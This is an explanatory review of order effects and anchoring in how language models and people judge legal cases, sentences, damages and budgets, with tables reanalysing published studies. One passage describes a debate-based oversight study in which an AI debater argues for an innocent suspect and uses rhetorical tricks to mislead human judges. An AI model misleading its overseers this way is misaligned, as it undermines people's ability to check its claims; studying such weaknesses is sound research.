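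GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) each completed 720 trials, about 180 for each combination of order and rating procedure. Every trial was a new conversation. The human ratings come from an earlier experiment, reported in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025). Its 120 participants included judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and people with no legal background. They read the cases in Polish, while the models read English translations.

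| Who rated | Number of ratings | Average final rating, exonerating part last | Average final rating, incriminating part last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Two | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | One | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Two | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People | One | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Two | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

In every row, the defendant seemed guiltier when the incriminating part came last. This is a recency effect, meaning that what comes last has more influence. With a single rating, the effect was larger for GPT-4o than for people and much smaller for GPT-5.2. None of three alternative sets of instructions eliminated the effect in either model.

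The gap of 0.23 for GPT-5.2 is weak evidence on its own. Ratings differ far more between the six cases than between the two orders, and random assignment gave each group a slightly different mix of cases, which could produce a gap of that size. Bessis and colleagues account for the differences between cases in their statistical analysis and find a clear order effect for GPT-5.2 when they combine the two rating procedures, but they do not report a separate test for the single rating.

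The researchers also repeated the test at a temperature of 0.2 instead of 1, and each model's average ratings at the two settings were almost perfectly correlated. This is good evidence that GPT-4o's order effect doesn't depend on the temperature. We can infer little from it about GPT-5.2, whose ratings depend so heavily on the case that they would correlate about as well even if the order effect had disappeared at the lower temperature.

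These figures are average ratings, so they don't show how many verdicts would change. A gap of 1.2 points could come from a small shift in all six cases or a large shift in two.

### A rating halfway through

Asking for an early rating adds no evidence, so it shouldn't affect the final rating. But asking people for one strengthened the influence of whichever part came last. It lowered their final ratings by 0.54 points when the exonerating part came last and raised them by 0.39 points when the incriminating part did.

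Asking GPT-4o for an early rating, by contrast, raised its final rating of the defendant's guilt in both orders, by 0.70 points when the exonerating part came last and by 1.27 when the incriminating part did. For GPT-5.2, the early rating made almost no difference when the exonerating part came last and added 0.33 points when the incriminating part did.

A lawyer could unintentionally recreate this condition by uploading the prosecution's file, asking the model for a first impression and then uploading the defence's file. The model's final answer might differ from the one it would have given after reading both files together.

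Bessis and colleagues do not establish the cause. The model's first rating remains in the conversation, so it may anchor the second. Asking any extra question might also have an effect. They suggest replacing the early rating with a neutral question unrelated to guilt. If the final ratings still shifted, the cause would be the interruption rather than the early judgment.

Studies of people have had mixed results on whether an order effect requires these early judgments. Qiao and Lagnado, psychologists at University College London, found a recency effect when people judged a case step by step, but no order effect when they judged it only at the end. Participants in the Polish experiment, however, showed a recency effect even when they gave only one rating.

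### Whose evidence comes last in a civil case

An earlier study, *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024), found a recency effect in Chinese civil cases, though the effect varied greatly between models. The researchers collected 657 cases, including disputes over leases, inheritance and unpaid wages. Six models received the plaintiff's claims and a list of each side's evidence. They first predicted what facts the court would find, then whether it would grant each claim in full, in part or not at all.

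For cases where both sides submitted evidence, the researchers ran one version with all the plaintiff's evidence last and another with all the defendant's last. The table shows how often the four general-purpose models predicted that the plaintiff would lose or win completely. The other two, small models trained on legal text, predicted a partial win at least 94 percent of the time in either order.

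| Model | Complete loss: plaintiff's evidence last | Complete loss: defendant's evidence last | Complete win: plaintiff's evidence last | Complete win: defendant's evidence last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 18% | 42% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 16% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1% | 2% | 29% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 Chinese 8B | 3% | 2% | 20% | 22% |

The researchers conclude that the models favour the party whose evidence comes last, but this mainly fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which predicted a complete loss ten times as often when the defendant's evidence came last. The small Llama model's predictions moved slightly in the other direction. Across all six models, the average share of predicted losses rose from 6.0 to 8.8 percent, but without Claude it rose only from 6.8 to 6.9 percent. The study also didn't measure how much the answers vary when the same prompt is repeated, so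 chance could explain many of the smaller differences.

The order also changed how accurate Claude seemed. It predicted 39.8 percent of the claims correctly when the plaintiff's evidence came last and 49.6 percent when the defendant's came last. Plaintiffs had lost 17 percent of these cases, and putting the defendant's evidence last happened to bring Claude's predicted rate of losses close to that figure. Testing only that order would have made Claude look considerably better at predicting judgments.

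### Swapping the parties' arguments

Unlike evidence, each side's argument is an attempt to persuade. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had models judge 15 hard cases, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Other models wrote an argument of up to 300 words for each party. The judging model received these arguments along with the facts and the legal question, and had to reason step by step before naming the winner.

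Suttle and Lillis tested the effect of order by swapping the parties and rerunning the trials in which GPT-4o had written one side's argument and GPT-5.1 the other's. They chose this pairing because it had the largest gap in advocate quality, which should make order matter less. They tested 20 set-ups, mostly pairs that compare the same model with more and less reasoning or a larger model with a smaller one. Swapping the parties changed the winner in 11 to 58 percent of the trials, depending on the set-up.

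Both Gemini 3.1 Pro set-ups had the lowest rate of changing the winner, 11.2 percent. The rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were between 14 and 18 percent. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the highest, 57.8 percent, about what tossing a coin for each answer would give. With more reasoning, GPT-5-nano's rate fell to 31.0 percent, but the rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose slightly.

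The published percentages are consistent with about 116 pairs of trials per set-up, which would give each rate a margin of error of roughly 6 to 9 points. The true uncertainty is larger because all the trials came from the same 15 cases. The leading models therefore differ too little to be ranked, but the gap between them and GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning is much too large to be chance.

Besides reordering the arguments, the swap reversed the order of the parties' names at the end of the instructions, where the judge is asked which party should win. A model that favours whichever name comes first in that question could change its answer even if the order of the arguments had no influence on it. If the parties also demand particular sentences or sums, the order of those numbers may have a separate effect.

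### Consistent bias or instability

A model can pick a different winner when the order of the two sides' arguments is swapped, either because it favours one place in the order or because its answers are unstable. A model that consistently favours the second argument would give an advantage to whichever side regularly goes second, such as defendants in a court where plaintiffs always go first. An unstable model gives neither side a regular advantage, but the result depends partly on luck.

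The published figures make it possible to tell these apart. When the winner changes, the model must have chosen the first-placed party both times or the second-placed party both times. Let a be the share of pairs in which it chose the first-placed party both times and b the share in which it chose the second-placed party both times. Let F be the share in which the winner changed and w the share of all answers that favour the first-placed party. Then:

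F = a + b

w = ½ + (a − b)/2

The second formula works because a pair with the same winner in both orders gives one answer for the first-placed party and one for the second-placed party. Solving for a gives a = (F + 2w − 1)/2. Mistral Small 3.2 changed the winner in 35.4 percent of the pairs and favoured the first-placed party in 35.3 percent of its answers, so a is about 3 percent and b about 32 percent.

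| Model acting as judge | Winner changed | First place both times | Second place both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 11.2% | 6.9% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 13.8% | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 18.1% | 2.6% | 15.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 23.3% | 2.6% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24.1% | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 3.0% | 32.4% |
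| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 30.2% | 27.6% |

Mistral Small has a strong position bias towards the second party, which explains nearly all of its changed results. GPT-5-nano changes its answer far more often, despite having almost no position bias.

Suttle and Lillis report a statistically significant position bias in eight of the 20 set-ups. Their table supports only seven, two favouring the first party and five the second, because the eighth, Gemini, chose the first party in just 51.3 percent of its answers. Their test also misses some bias because it counts every answer, including those from pairs in which the same party won in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning narrowly missed significance on that test, but when swapping the order changed its verdict, it had chosen the second-placed party about six times as often as the first, a split that chance would rarely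 produce.

Claude Haiku 4.5's preference for second place also appears outside law. In *BayesJudge* (2026), three models compared pairs of text summaries in both orders. Haiku gave order-dependent answers on 908 pairs. It favoured whichever summary came second both times in 794 of them, and whichever came first in only one. GPT-4o-mini also mostly favoured the second summary, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had a much weaker preference. Finding Haiku's preference in two such different tasks suggests that it doesn't depend on legal content.

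### How much would have changed anyway

Suttle and Lillis did not rerun these prompts unchanged to measure how often the results varied. They instead asked each model to decide the cases repeatedly without any arguments, and recorded how often it gave its most common answer for each case. GPT-5.1 with low reasoning did so 89 percent of the time. They compared the other 11 percent of answers with the 13.8 percent of results that changed after a swap, and concluded that order had a substantially greater effect than ordinary variation for almost all the models.

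That comparison understates how often chance alone can change a result. Two identical runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which for GPT-5.1 with low reasoning is 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or 19.6 percent. That is more than the 13.8 percent observed after the swap. The same was true of four more of the 20 set-ups, namely both Gemini 3.1 Pro set-ups, Qwen3-32B without reasoning and Magistral Small, where the winner changed less often than the formula predicts.

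The formula isn't exact either, because the published consistency is an average over the cases. Suppose the average is 90 percent. If the model gives its usual answer 90 percent of the time in every case, two runs will disagree 18 percent of the time. But if it always gives the same answer in four-fifths of the cases and splits evenly between two answers in the rest, two runs will disagree only 10 percent of the time. The rate of disagreement between identical requests therefore lies between 1 − p and 2p(1 − p), where p is the average consistency.

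| Model acting as judge | Winner changed after swap | Expected from two identical requests without arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 11.2% | 8–15% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 13.8% | 11–20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 18.1% | 3–6% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24.1% | 12–21% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 12–21% |
| Magistral Small | 37.9% | 29–41% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 28–40% |

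On this evidence, order probably affects Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Small and GPT-5-nano. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 with low reasoning, ordinary variation could explain every changed result. The total rate of change can miss an order effect. Magistral Small's rate falls within the expected range, but the model chose second place both times in 28.4 percent of the pairs and first place both times in only 9.5 percent, an imbalance that random variation wouldn't normally produce.

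A more serious problem with the baseline is that deciding a case without arguments is a different task from deciding one with them. Two strong arguments could turn an easy case into a close one and make the model less stable, while one very persuasive argument could settle a close case and make the model more stable. The ranges in the table could therefore be too high or too low for the prompts that Suttle and Lillis swapped, and no formula can correct for that.

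### Speaking order with human judges

People may also respond to the order of arguments, though the most striking recent result is hard to interpret. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The debaters alternated for three turns each, and the reader then decided who was guilty. The study mainly tested whether rhetorical tricks, such as jargon and padding, could mislead readers.

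The readers were right 63 percent of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when that debater spoke second. Among the 72 people who read debates without added tricks, the figures were 75 and 32 percent. Even though the second debater had the last word, this looks like a large primacy effect, meaning that what comes first has more influence. That would be the opposite of the recency effect in the Polish cases.

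But the researchers used only four stories and kept the speaking order fixed within each. The debater accusing the culprit spoke first in "Our Quarterback Is Missing" and "The Diamond Necklace", and 72 and 66 percent of readers who explained their decision got these stories right. That debater spoke second in "The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy" and "The Missing Briefcase", where 51 and 29 percent of these readers were right. Speaking first may have helped, or the first two stories may have been easier.

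The speaking order is balanced across the four stories, as the researchers say, but they would have needed to run each story in both orders to separate the effect of order from the story's difficulty. Suttle and Lillis did this with their cases. Until someone does it with these stories, the difference between 63 and 41 percent is a reason to test for a primacy effect in people, but not a good estimate of its size.

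### The position of answer options

Researchers often test legal knowledge with multiple-choice questions, but a model can keep choosing the same letter regardless of which answer it stands for. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example from school science. The researchers asked Phi-3-mini, a small model, which type of energy a radiator gives off. It correctly answered "A" when A was "heat". When they moved "heat" to B, C and D in turn, it still answered "A", which now stood for "electrical", "solar" and "light".

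The model's probabilities show that the content still influenced it. In those three versions, "heat" had a probability of 44, 44 and 32 percent, while the wrong option at A had 56, 56 and 68 percent. The correct answer had a substantial probability in every position, but the model's bias toward the letter A was stronger.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model's answers depend on order. Suppose a tester asks two models every question in four different orders, and each model gets 75 percent of its answers right. The first model gets three-quarters of the questions right in every order and gives the same wrong answer to the others each time, so its answers never change. The second gets every question right in three orders and wrong in the fourth, so its answer changes on every question. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) found that some ways of asking reduced sensitivity to order without improving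 accuracy.

A model's tendency to favor a particular letter matters more when a lawyer asks it to sort thousands of documents into lettered categories than when a lawyer asks it to write an analysis. It can also distort research on legal reasoning, because if A always stands for "covered", a preference for A looks like a bias toward the policyholder.

### Possible causes

The preference for certain answer letters has the best-supported explanation. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal exam questions, cites earlier work on 20 models that traced the preference to extra probability on the letters A to D themselves. That explanation doesn't apply directly to evidence or arguments, which aren't labelled with letters. Explanations for their order effects are still conjecture.

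One possibility is sequential updating, in which a reader forms a view after each piece of evidence and then adjusts it. Suppose someone starts at 5 on the ten-point guilt scale and moves halfway towards the rating each new part supports, which is 8 for the incriminating part and 2 for the exonerating part. If the incriminating part comes first, the rating goes from 5 to 6.5 and then to 4.25. If it comes last, the rating goes from 5 to 3.5 and then to 5.75. The final ratings differ by 1.5 points because the second adjustment halves the effect of the first.

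This account fits Qiao and Lagnado's finding that order mattered only when people judged step by step, and the larger gaps in the Polish cases after an early rating. But nobody has shown that a model forms a view of the defendant after the first part unless someone asks for one. A model processes text from left to right, so its representation of the second part can depend on the first, but not the reverse. It is unknown whether this asymmetry gives later evidence more weight.

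A second possibility is that closeness to the question matters more than sequence. The last piece of evidence is also the closest to the question, and Bessis and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the two effects. Adding neutral filler between the evidence and the question might separate them. If the recency effect shrank as the filler grew, closeness would be a likely cause. *Legal Fact Prediction* suggests, but does not test, that the bias may come from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs different parts of its input.

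Models may also have learned from ordinary writing that later statements tend to correct or conclude earlier ones, as Bessis and colleagues suggest. In a newspaper report, it makes sense to give more weight to "police later released him" than to the arrest in the first paragraph. The same habit would be a mistake in a case file ordered by court procedure. To test this explanation, a researcher could state in every version that a computer had chosen the order at random. If a model was treating the last part as an update, the effect of order should then be smaller.

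Explanations in which later material counts for more can't account for all the results, because some models favour what comes first. In the same 15 cases, DeepSeek Reasoner leaned towards the party placed first, while Mistral Small leaned towards the party placed second. Differences in training may be responsible, but the published tests compare finished models, so they can't show which part of the training matters.

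Looking inside models may eventually help identify verdicts that depend on order. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of four small models as they compared two texts. Using activity from only one order, the classifier predicted whether swapping the texts would change the verdict, and did so better than a method that used only external information, such as the model's first choice. The classifier may be detecting a preference for a position or only that the two texts are closely matched, but it predicts equally well either way.

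## Irrelevant numbers in sentencing, damages and budget advice

A prison term or an award of damages is a number, and the case file contains many others, such as the date of the offence or the sum each side demands. Some of these should affect the decision, but others can influence it when they should not, which is called anchoring.

### Random demands and experienced lawyers

The best-known legal experiments on anchoring are in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the method. Practising judges and prosecutors, with an average of 13 years' experience, read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation and were clearly told that the number was random. They judged whether the demand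 was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence. Those who saw the higher demand gave longer sentences.

Some participants might not have believed that the number was random, so in another experiment junior lawyers set the demand themselves by rolling dice, which the researchers had loaded to produce a three or a nine. Afterward, 79 percent of the lawyers described the result as irrelevant to their decision. Yet *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the experiment for a model, reports that their average sentence was 5.28 months after a three and 7.81 months after a nine. In this line of research, judges were influenced by the numbers as much as junior lawyers were, despite their greater experience, and felt more certain of their sentences.

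The evidence that truly irrelevant numbers have an effect is weaker than these results suggest. Participants had to compare the demand with their own view before choosing a sentence, and *Combined Anchoring* (Imhoff and Nickolaus, 2021) points out that the effect disappeared without that step in one of Englich's other experiments. *When Relevance Matters* (Gloeckner and Englich, 2015) found that relevant numbers can have larger effects than irrelevant ones. The clearly irrelevant numbers in that study had no effect, according to *Combined Anchoring*.

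Numbers that people just happen to see may have even less influence. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a 2008 experiment with such numbers whose effect did not appear when other researchers repeated it with a much larger sample. Anchoring has held up well in repeat studies of the classic procedure, in which people first compare the anchor with the quantity they are estimating. Putting a stray number in a model's prompt is therefore a different test from asking the model to compare that number with its answer.

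### The anchoring index

An anchoring index measures how far the answer moves for each unit by which the anchor moves:

anchoring index = (answer with high anchor − answer with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor had no influence, and an index of 1 means the answer moved as far as the anchor did. For the lawyers who rolled dice, the index is (7.81 − 5.28) / (9 − 3) = 2.53 / 6, or 0.42, so each extra month on the dice added about 13 days to the sentence.

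*Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, summarises another experiment, in which a computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded a sentence of either 12 or 34 months. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost eight months longer. Dividing that by the 22-month difference between the demands gives an index of about 0.36.

Very different behaviour can produce the same index. Suppose ten judges each give 10 months when the prosecutor demands 10, and the demand then rises to 20. The index is 0.4 if every judge moves to 14 months, and also if four move to 20 and six stay at 10, because the average is 14 in both cases. Using medians would give 0.4 in the first case and 0 in the second, where the middle judge did not move. A tester can tell which pattern occurred by looking at the individual answers.

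### Two demands in one courtroom

A real judge usually hears a demand from each side. Imhoff and Nickolaus gave 475 German law students a detailed manslaughter file and asked them to choose a prison sentence. The defendant had found his partner kissing another man in a bar and hit the man over the head with a glass bottle. The students did not have to comment on the demands before choosing a sentence. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data.

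| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 months | 75 months | 89.5 months | 87.9 months |
| 153 months | 75 months | 102.9 months | 102.6 months |
| 153 months | 27 months | 84.7 months | 85.8 months |

Raising the prosecution's demand by 48 months added 13 to 15 months to the average sentence, about 30% of the increase. Raising the defence's demand by the same amount added 17 to 18 months, about 36%. Which side came first made no detectable difference.

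Englich had argued that defendants might do better if their lawyers spoke first, partly because a prosecutor's demand also pulls the defence lawyer's recommendation towards it. The manslaughter experiment doesn't test this influence, because the researchers fixed both demands in advance. It shows only that a given pair of demands has the same effect in either order, at least for students who could reread them.

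The distance between the demands also affected how widely the sentences varied. In the top and bottom rows of the table, the two demands average 90 months and the mean sentences are similar, but the standard deviation was 14 to 21 months in the top row and 28 to 31 in the bottom row. Imhoff and Nickolaus infer that some students followed the prosecution and others the defence, instead of each choosing a sentence midway between the demands. If so, extreme demands on both sides would leave the average sentence unchanged but make a defendant's sentence depend more on which judge hears the case.

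Following these demands may also be reasonable, because they came from legal professionals who had argued the case, and a student unsure of the usual sentence could treat them as expert opinions. That reason doesn't apply to a number rolled on dice, and it applies only weakly to a demand from a computer science student.

### Claims and caps in injury cases

Campbell, Chao and colleagues report in *Countering the Plaintiffs Anchor* (2016) that numerous studies have found that a lawyer's suggested figure strongly affects jurors' awards, regardless of the strength of the evidence. The slogan for this finding, "the more you ask for, the more you get", comes from a 1996 study by Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein, in which undergraduates acted as jurors in simulated injury cases. Englich notes in her review that the amount requested influenced both the award and how likely people thought it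 was that the defendant had caused the injury.

The effect on the award is partly defensible, because pain has no market price and a lawyer's figure at least gives jurors a sense of scale. The effect on causation is much harder to defend, since asking for more money is not evidence of who caused an injury.

Legal limits can have a similar effect. LexBlog's *Anchors Aweigh* (2014) describes an experiment in which Canadian trial judges set damages for pain and suffering in an invented case. Judges reminded of a $300,000 cap awarded about $100,000 on average, twice as much as the others. A cap should lower awards that would exceed it and not affect the rest. The judges might reply that if $300,000 is right for the worst injuries, knowing this helps them value lesser ones. The reminder would then be useful information, but it is unclear whether it justified doubling the award.

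### A dice roll before a shoplifting sentence

Imperatrice and colleagues tested whether a dice roll would influence the sentence that Jev, the answer-choosing system from the contract test, gave in a shoplifting case. They described the same case each time, after first stating that two dice had been tossed and giving their sum. Jev assigned probabilities to sentences from three to nine months, and the researchers used these to calculate an average sentence. They collected 500 responses for each sum from 2 to 12 in the autumn of 2026.

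The implied sentence was 6.248 months after a sum of 3 and 6.550 months after a sum of 9. The difference of 0.302 months, about nine days, gives an index of 0.05, compared with 0.42 for the junior lawyers.

This doesn't show that Jev is eight times more resistant than a lawyer. The lawyers' dice set a prosecutor's demand in months, which the lawyers then had to assess, while Jev's dice had no stated connection with the sentence. The answer scale also limited how far Jev's answers could move. A system that couldn't tell which sentence was right, and gave every option on the scale the same probability, would average six months after any roll. Jev's probabilities were not far from equal. Its average confidence, which measures how concentrated the probabilities are, never exceeded 17.6 percent and fell to 0.8 percent after a sum of 12.

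The results also don't fit a simple pull towards the anchor, because the implied sentence fell as the dice total rose from 2 to 4 and generally increased only from 5 onwards. The test used only one case. Every prompt included a dice roll, so the experiment can't show what sentence Jev would have given without one.

### Fjords and slot machines

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on a broader set of 100 questions called SynAnchors. Sixty used a comparison. For example, a model had to say whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords and then estimate the number. The other 40 began with an irrelevant number, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's weight.

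The researchers asked each version of each question up to 100 times. They counted a comparison question as anchored if the high and low anchors produced a statistically significant difference and an index above 0.4. For stray numbers, they required a significant difference and an average change of more than 20 percent.

| Model | Average index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Stray-number questions anchored |
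|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

Huang and colleagues put the usual human index at 0.4 to 0.6. Six of the 11 models scored within or above that range, but the largest models scored below it. The two reasoning models had the lowest indices, but they also differ from the others in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

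Two features of the scoring can make anchoring look stronger than it is. The index ignores the direction of the change, so a shift away from the anchor counts the same as a shift towards it. The measure for stray numbers also includes ordinary variation between runs. If a model's answers vary with a standard deviation of 20 percent, two answers to the same question will differ by about 23 percent on average. The researchers reduce this problem by dropping the most extreme answers and requiring a significant difference, but an inconsistent model can still exceed the 20 percent threshold more easily than a consistent one.

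Stray numbers influenced GPT-4o and Qwen3 at low rates, which is encouraging for a lawyer worried that file references will affect an answer. The comparison questions are a better guide to what happens when a user asks, "Is $2 million too much?" and then requests a figure.

### Earlier scores in the file

Models increasingly receive the results of earlier reviews with the material they assess. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these results affect a new review. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was good enough to accept. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading instructions. Another also said that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and a "prior score". The models were not told that this score was a random number below 3.99. About 185,000 of the 192,000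 attempted evaluations produced a usable score.

| Model | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

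For every model except Llama 3.1 8B, the scores fell by more than the choice of texts would easily explain. The largest drops were in two of the most capable models tested, unlike in SynAnchors. Kapetanovic and colleagues do not attribute the whole change to the prior score, because the prompt that included it also gave an attempt number and was laid out differently. A text that had needed several attempts might look worse even without a score.

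The exact size of the earlier score sometimes seemed not to affect GPT-4.1's grades. On one piece of creative writing, the average grade was 5.00 without an earlier score and 4.36 with one, but the probability that the grade would begin with a 4 was almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The researchers call this a threshold-like pattern, though looking only at the first digit would miss a change from 4.5 to 4.2. On a summary in another test, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's grade by about 0.27 (an anchoring index of 0.27). The same model can therefore respond to the size of the number on one task and perhaps only to its presence on another.

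The test most relevant to legal work used 441 marketing messages that people had classed as compliant, drifting from the rules or prohibited. An older classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of these errors when it didn't see the old label, but only 11.3 percent when it did. For the messages the classifier had labeled correctly, the researchers supplied a false earlier label. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these messages correctly without the false label, and it switched to that label on 17 of them.

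A real low score from an earlier reviewer would be some evidence of poor work, so a model isn't necessarily irrational to give it weight. But a second review is useful mainly because it is independent. If a firm asks a model to check a paralegal's classification of documents and includes that classification in the prompt, the model's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that the classification is correct.

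### What happens inside the model

Researchers have also looked for the parts of a model through which an anchor affects its answer. In activation patching, they run the model once normally and once with a damaged input. They then repeat the damaged run while restoring one piece of internal activity from the normal run. If the original answer returns, that piece carried information the answer depended on.

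Huang and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B on ten questions that had produced anchoring. The model processes text through 32 layers in sequence. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in layers before the middle, and even there they generally had no more influence than the words naming the subject of the question. The researchers conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning that it acts while the model is still combining words into larger units of meaning.

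Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, found that this conclusion doesn't hold for every family of models. They used attribution patching, a faster method that estimates each connection's effect without rerunning the model for each one. It multiplies how much the anchor changes a connection's activity by how strongly that activity affects the result. If the activity rises by 0.2 and each unit of increase lowers the result by 3, the estimated effect is −0.6.

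The study measured the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the option matching the anchor. In one example, the correct answer was 27 days and the anchor was 15 or 49. The study also compared each prompt with a copy in which a string of Xs replaced the number, to separate the number's effect from that of the sentence around it.

The connections with the largest effects were mostly in the earlier layers of two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, but in the middle and later layers of two versions of Qwen2.5 7B. Within each model, about two-thirds of the most important 5 percent of connections were the same for high and low anchors. A repair that worked for inflated damages claims might therefore also work for very low offers.

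The connections were less stable across training. For low anchors, the top 5 percent of connections in the basic version of Qwen accounted for 92 percent of the anchor's effect on that model. When the researchers selected the same number of connections using the version trained to follow instructions, they accounted for only 29 percent. Developers would need to recheck a repair after further training.

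The number of answer options also affected whether anchoring appeared. The instruction-trained Qwen's answers moved in the expected direction for both high and low anchors on 66 percent of the questions when it had nine options, but on only 2 percent when it had two. A test that offers only a short and a long sentence could therefore miss an effect that would appear on a finer scale.

Models seem easier to anchor when they are less confident. In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that versions of Llama and Qwen followed the anchor when they were unsure, even if they were right, and resisted it when they were confident, even if they were wrong.

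Simple arithmetic may explain part of this. Suppose an anchor halves the odds of the answer the model would otherwise prefer. A probability of 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1, which fall to 1 to 2, or 33 percent. A probability of 99 percent falls only to 98 percent. Jev's low confidence about the shoplifting sentence fits this account, though a single case can't confirm it.

If the pattern extends to legal questions, anchors should matter most where the law gives the least guidance, such as in valuing pain and suffering. The pattern also means that resisting an anchor is not a sign of accuracy. These studies of model internals used factual questions and models with seven or eight billion parameters, so they may not describe how a leading model of 2026 chooses a criminal sentence.

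### Minimum wages and last year's budget

None of these model tests varies the sum a claimant demands or an agency's budget from the previous year. An older policy experiment comes closer. In *The Minimum Wage as an Anchor*, Soatto (2022) asked US residents and GPT-3, a model from 2020, what hourly wage would be fair for a materials worker, and stated a minimum wage in some versions of the question.

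When no minimum wage was stated, people named a fair wage higher than the minimum in every US city and state at the time. Stating a minimum between $5 and $15 moved their average answer towards that figure, and it had a similar effect on GPT-3. A legal minimum is a good reason to raise an answer below it but a much weaker reason to lower one above it, though a low minimum might suggest a low cost of living.

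When Soatto stated a minimum of $50 or $100, the answers split into two groups. Most people followed the unrealistic figure, while the rest stayed closer to the wage they would have named anyway. Most of GPT-3's answers stayed close to its usual wage, and only a small share followed the figure. The average would describe neither group well, so it helps to look at the individual answers when a claimant demands an absurd sum.

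Soatto also gave GPT-3 a question from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 anchoring experiment, about the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Its most likely answer was 9 percent after an anchor of 10 percent and 54 percent after an anchor of 65 percent, an index of 45 / 55, or 0.82. People in the original experiment estimated 25 and 45 percent with the same anchors, an index of 0.36. These results show that a model can be highly susceptible to anchors, but GPT-3 is several generations old and current models may differ.

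### Telling information from anchoring

An index above zero is sometimes justified. A statutory range limits the sentence, and last year's budget may reveal costs that a new estimate missed. To judge a model's answer, a tester therefore needs to know what index a sensible adviser would have.

Suppose a city asks a model to recommend next year's library budget. Staff have estimated that the planned services will cost $2.4 million. A tester adds either $2 million or $3 million to the request as an extra figure, and varies what that figure means.

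| What the added figure is | Sensible answers | Sensible index |
|---|---|---|
| The value of an unrelated parking contract | $2.4m and $2.4m | 0 |
| A legal limit on library spending | $2.0m and $2.4m | 0.4 |
| Last year's library budget | Depends on how informative it is | Usually between 0 and 1 |

For last year's budget, the tester can calculate a benchmark. Suppose the staff estimate is typically wrong by $0.2 million, last year's budget is typically wrong by $0.4 million as a guide to next year's needs, and the two errors are unrelated. The best way to combine them weights each figure by one divided by the square of its typical error. The weight on last year's budget is then:

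(1 / 0.4²) / (1 / 0.4² + 1 / 0.2²) = 6.25 / 31.25 = 0.2

A model that weighted last year's budget properly would recommend $2.32 million after the low budget and $2.52 million after the high one, which gives an index of 0.2. An index of 0.6 would mean that the model had given last year's budget three times the proper weight. If the staff had already used last year's figures in their estimate, the proper weight would be lower and could be zero.

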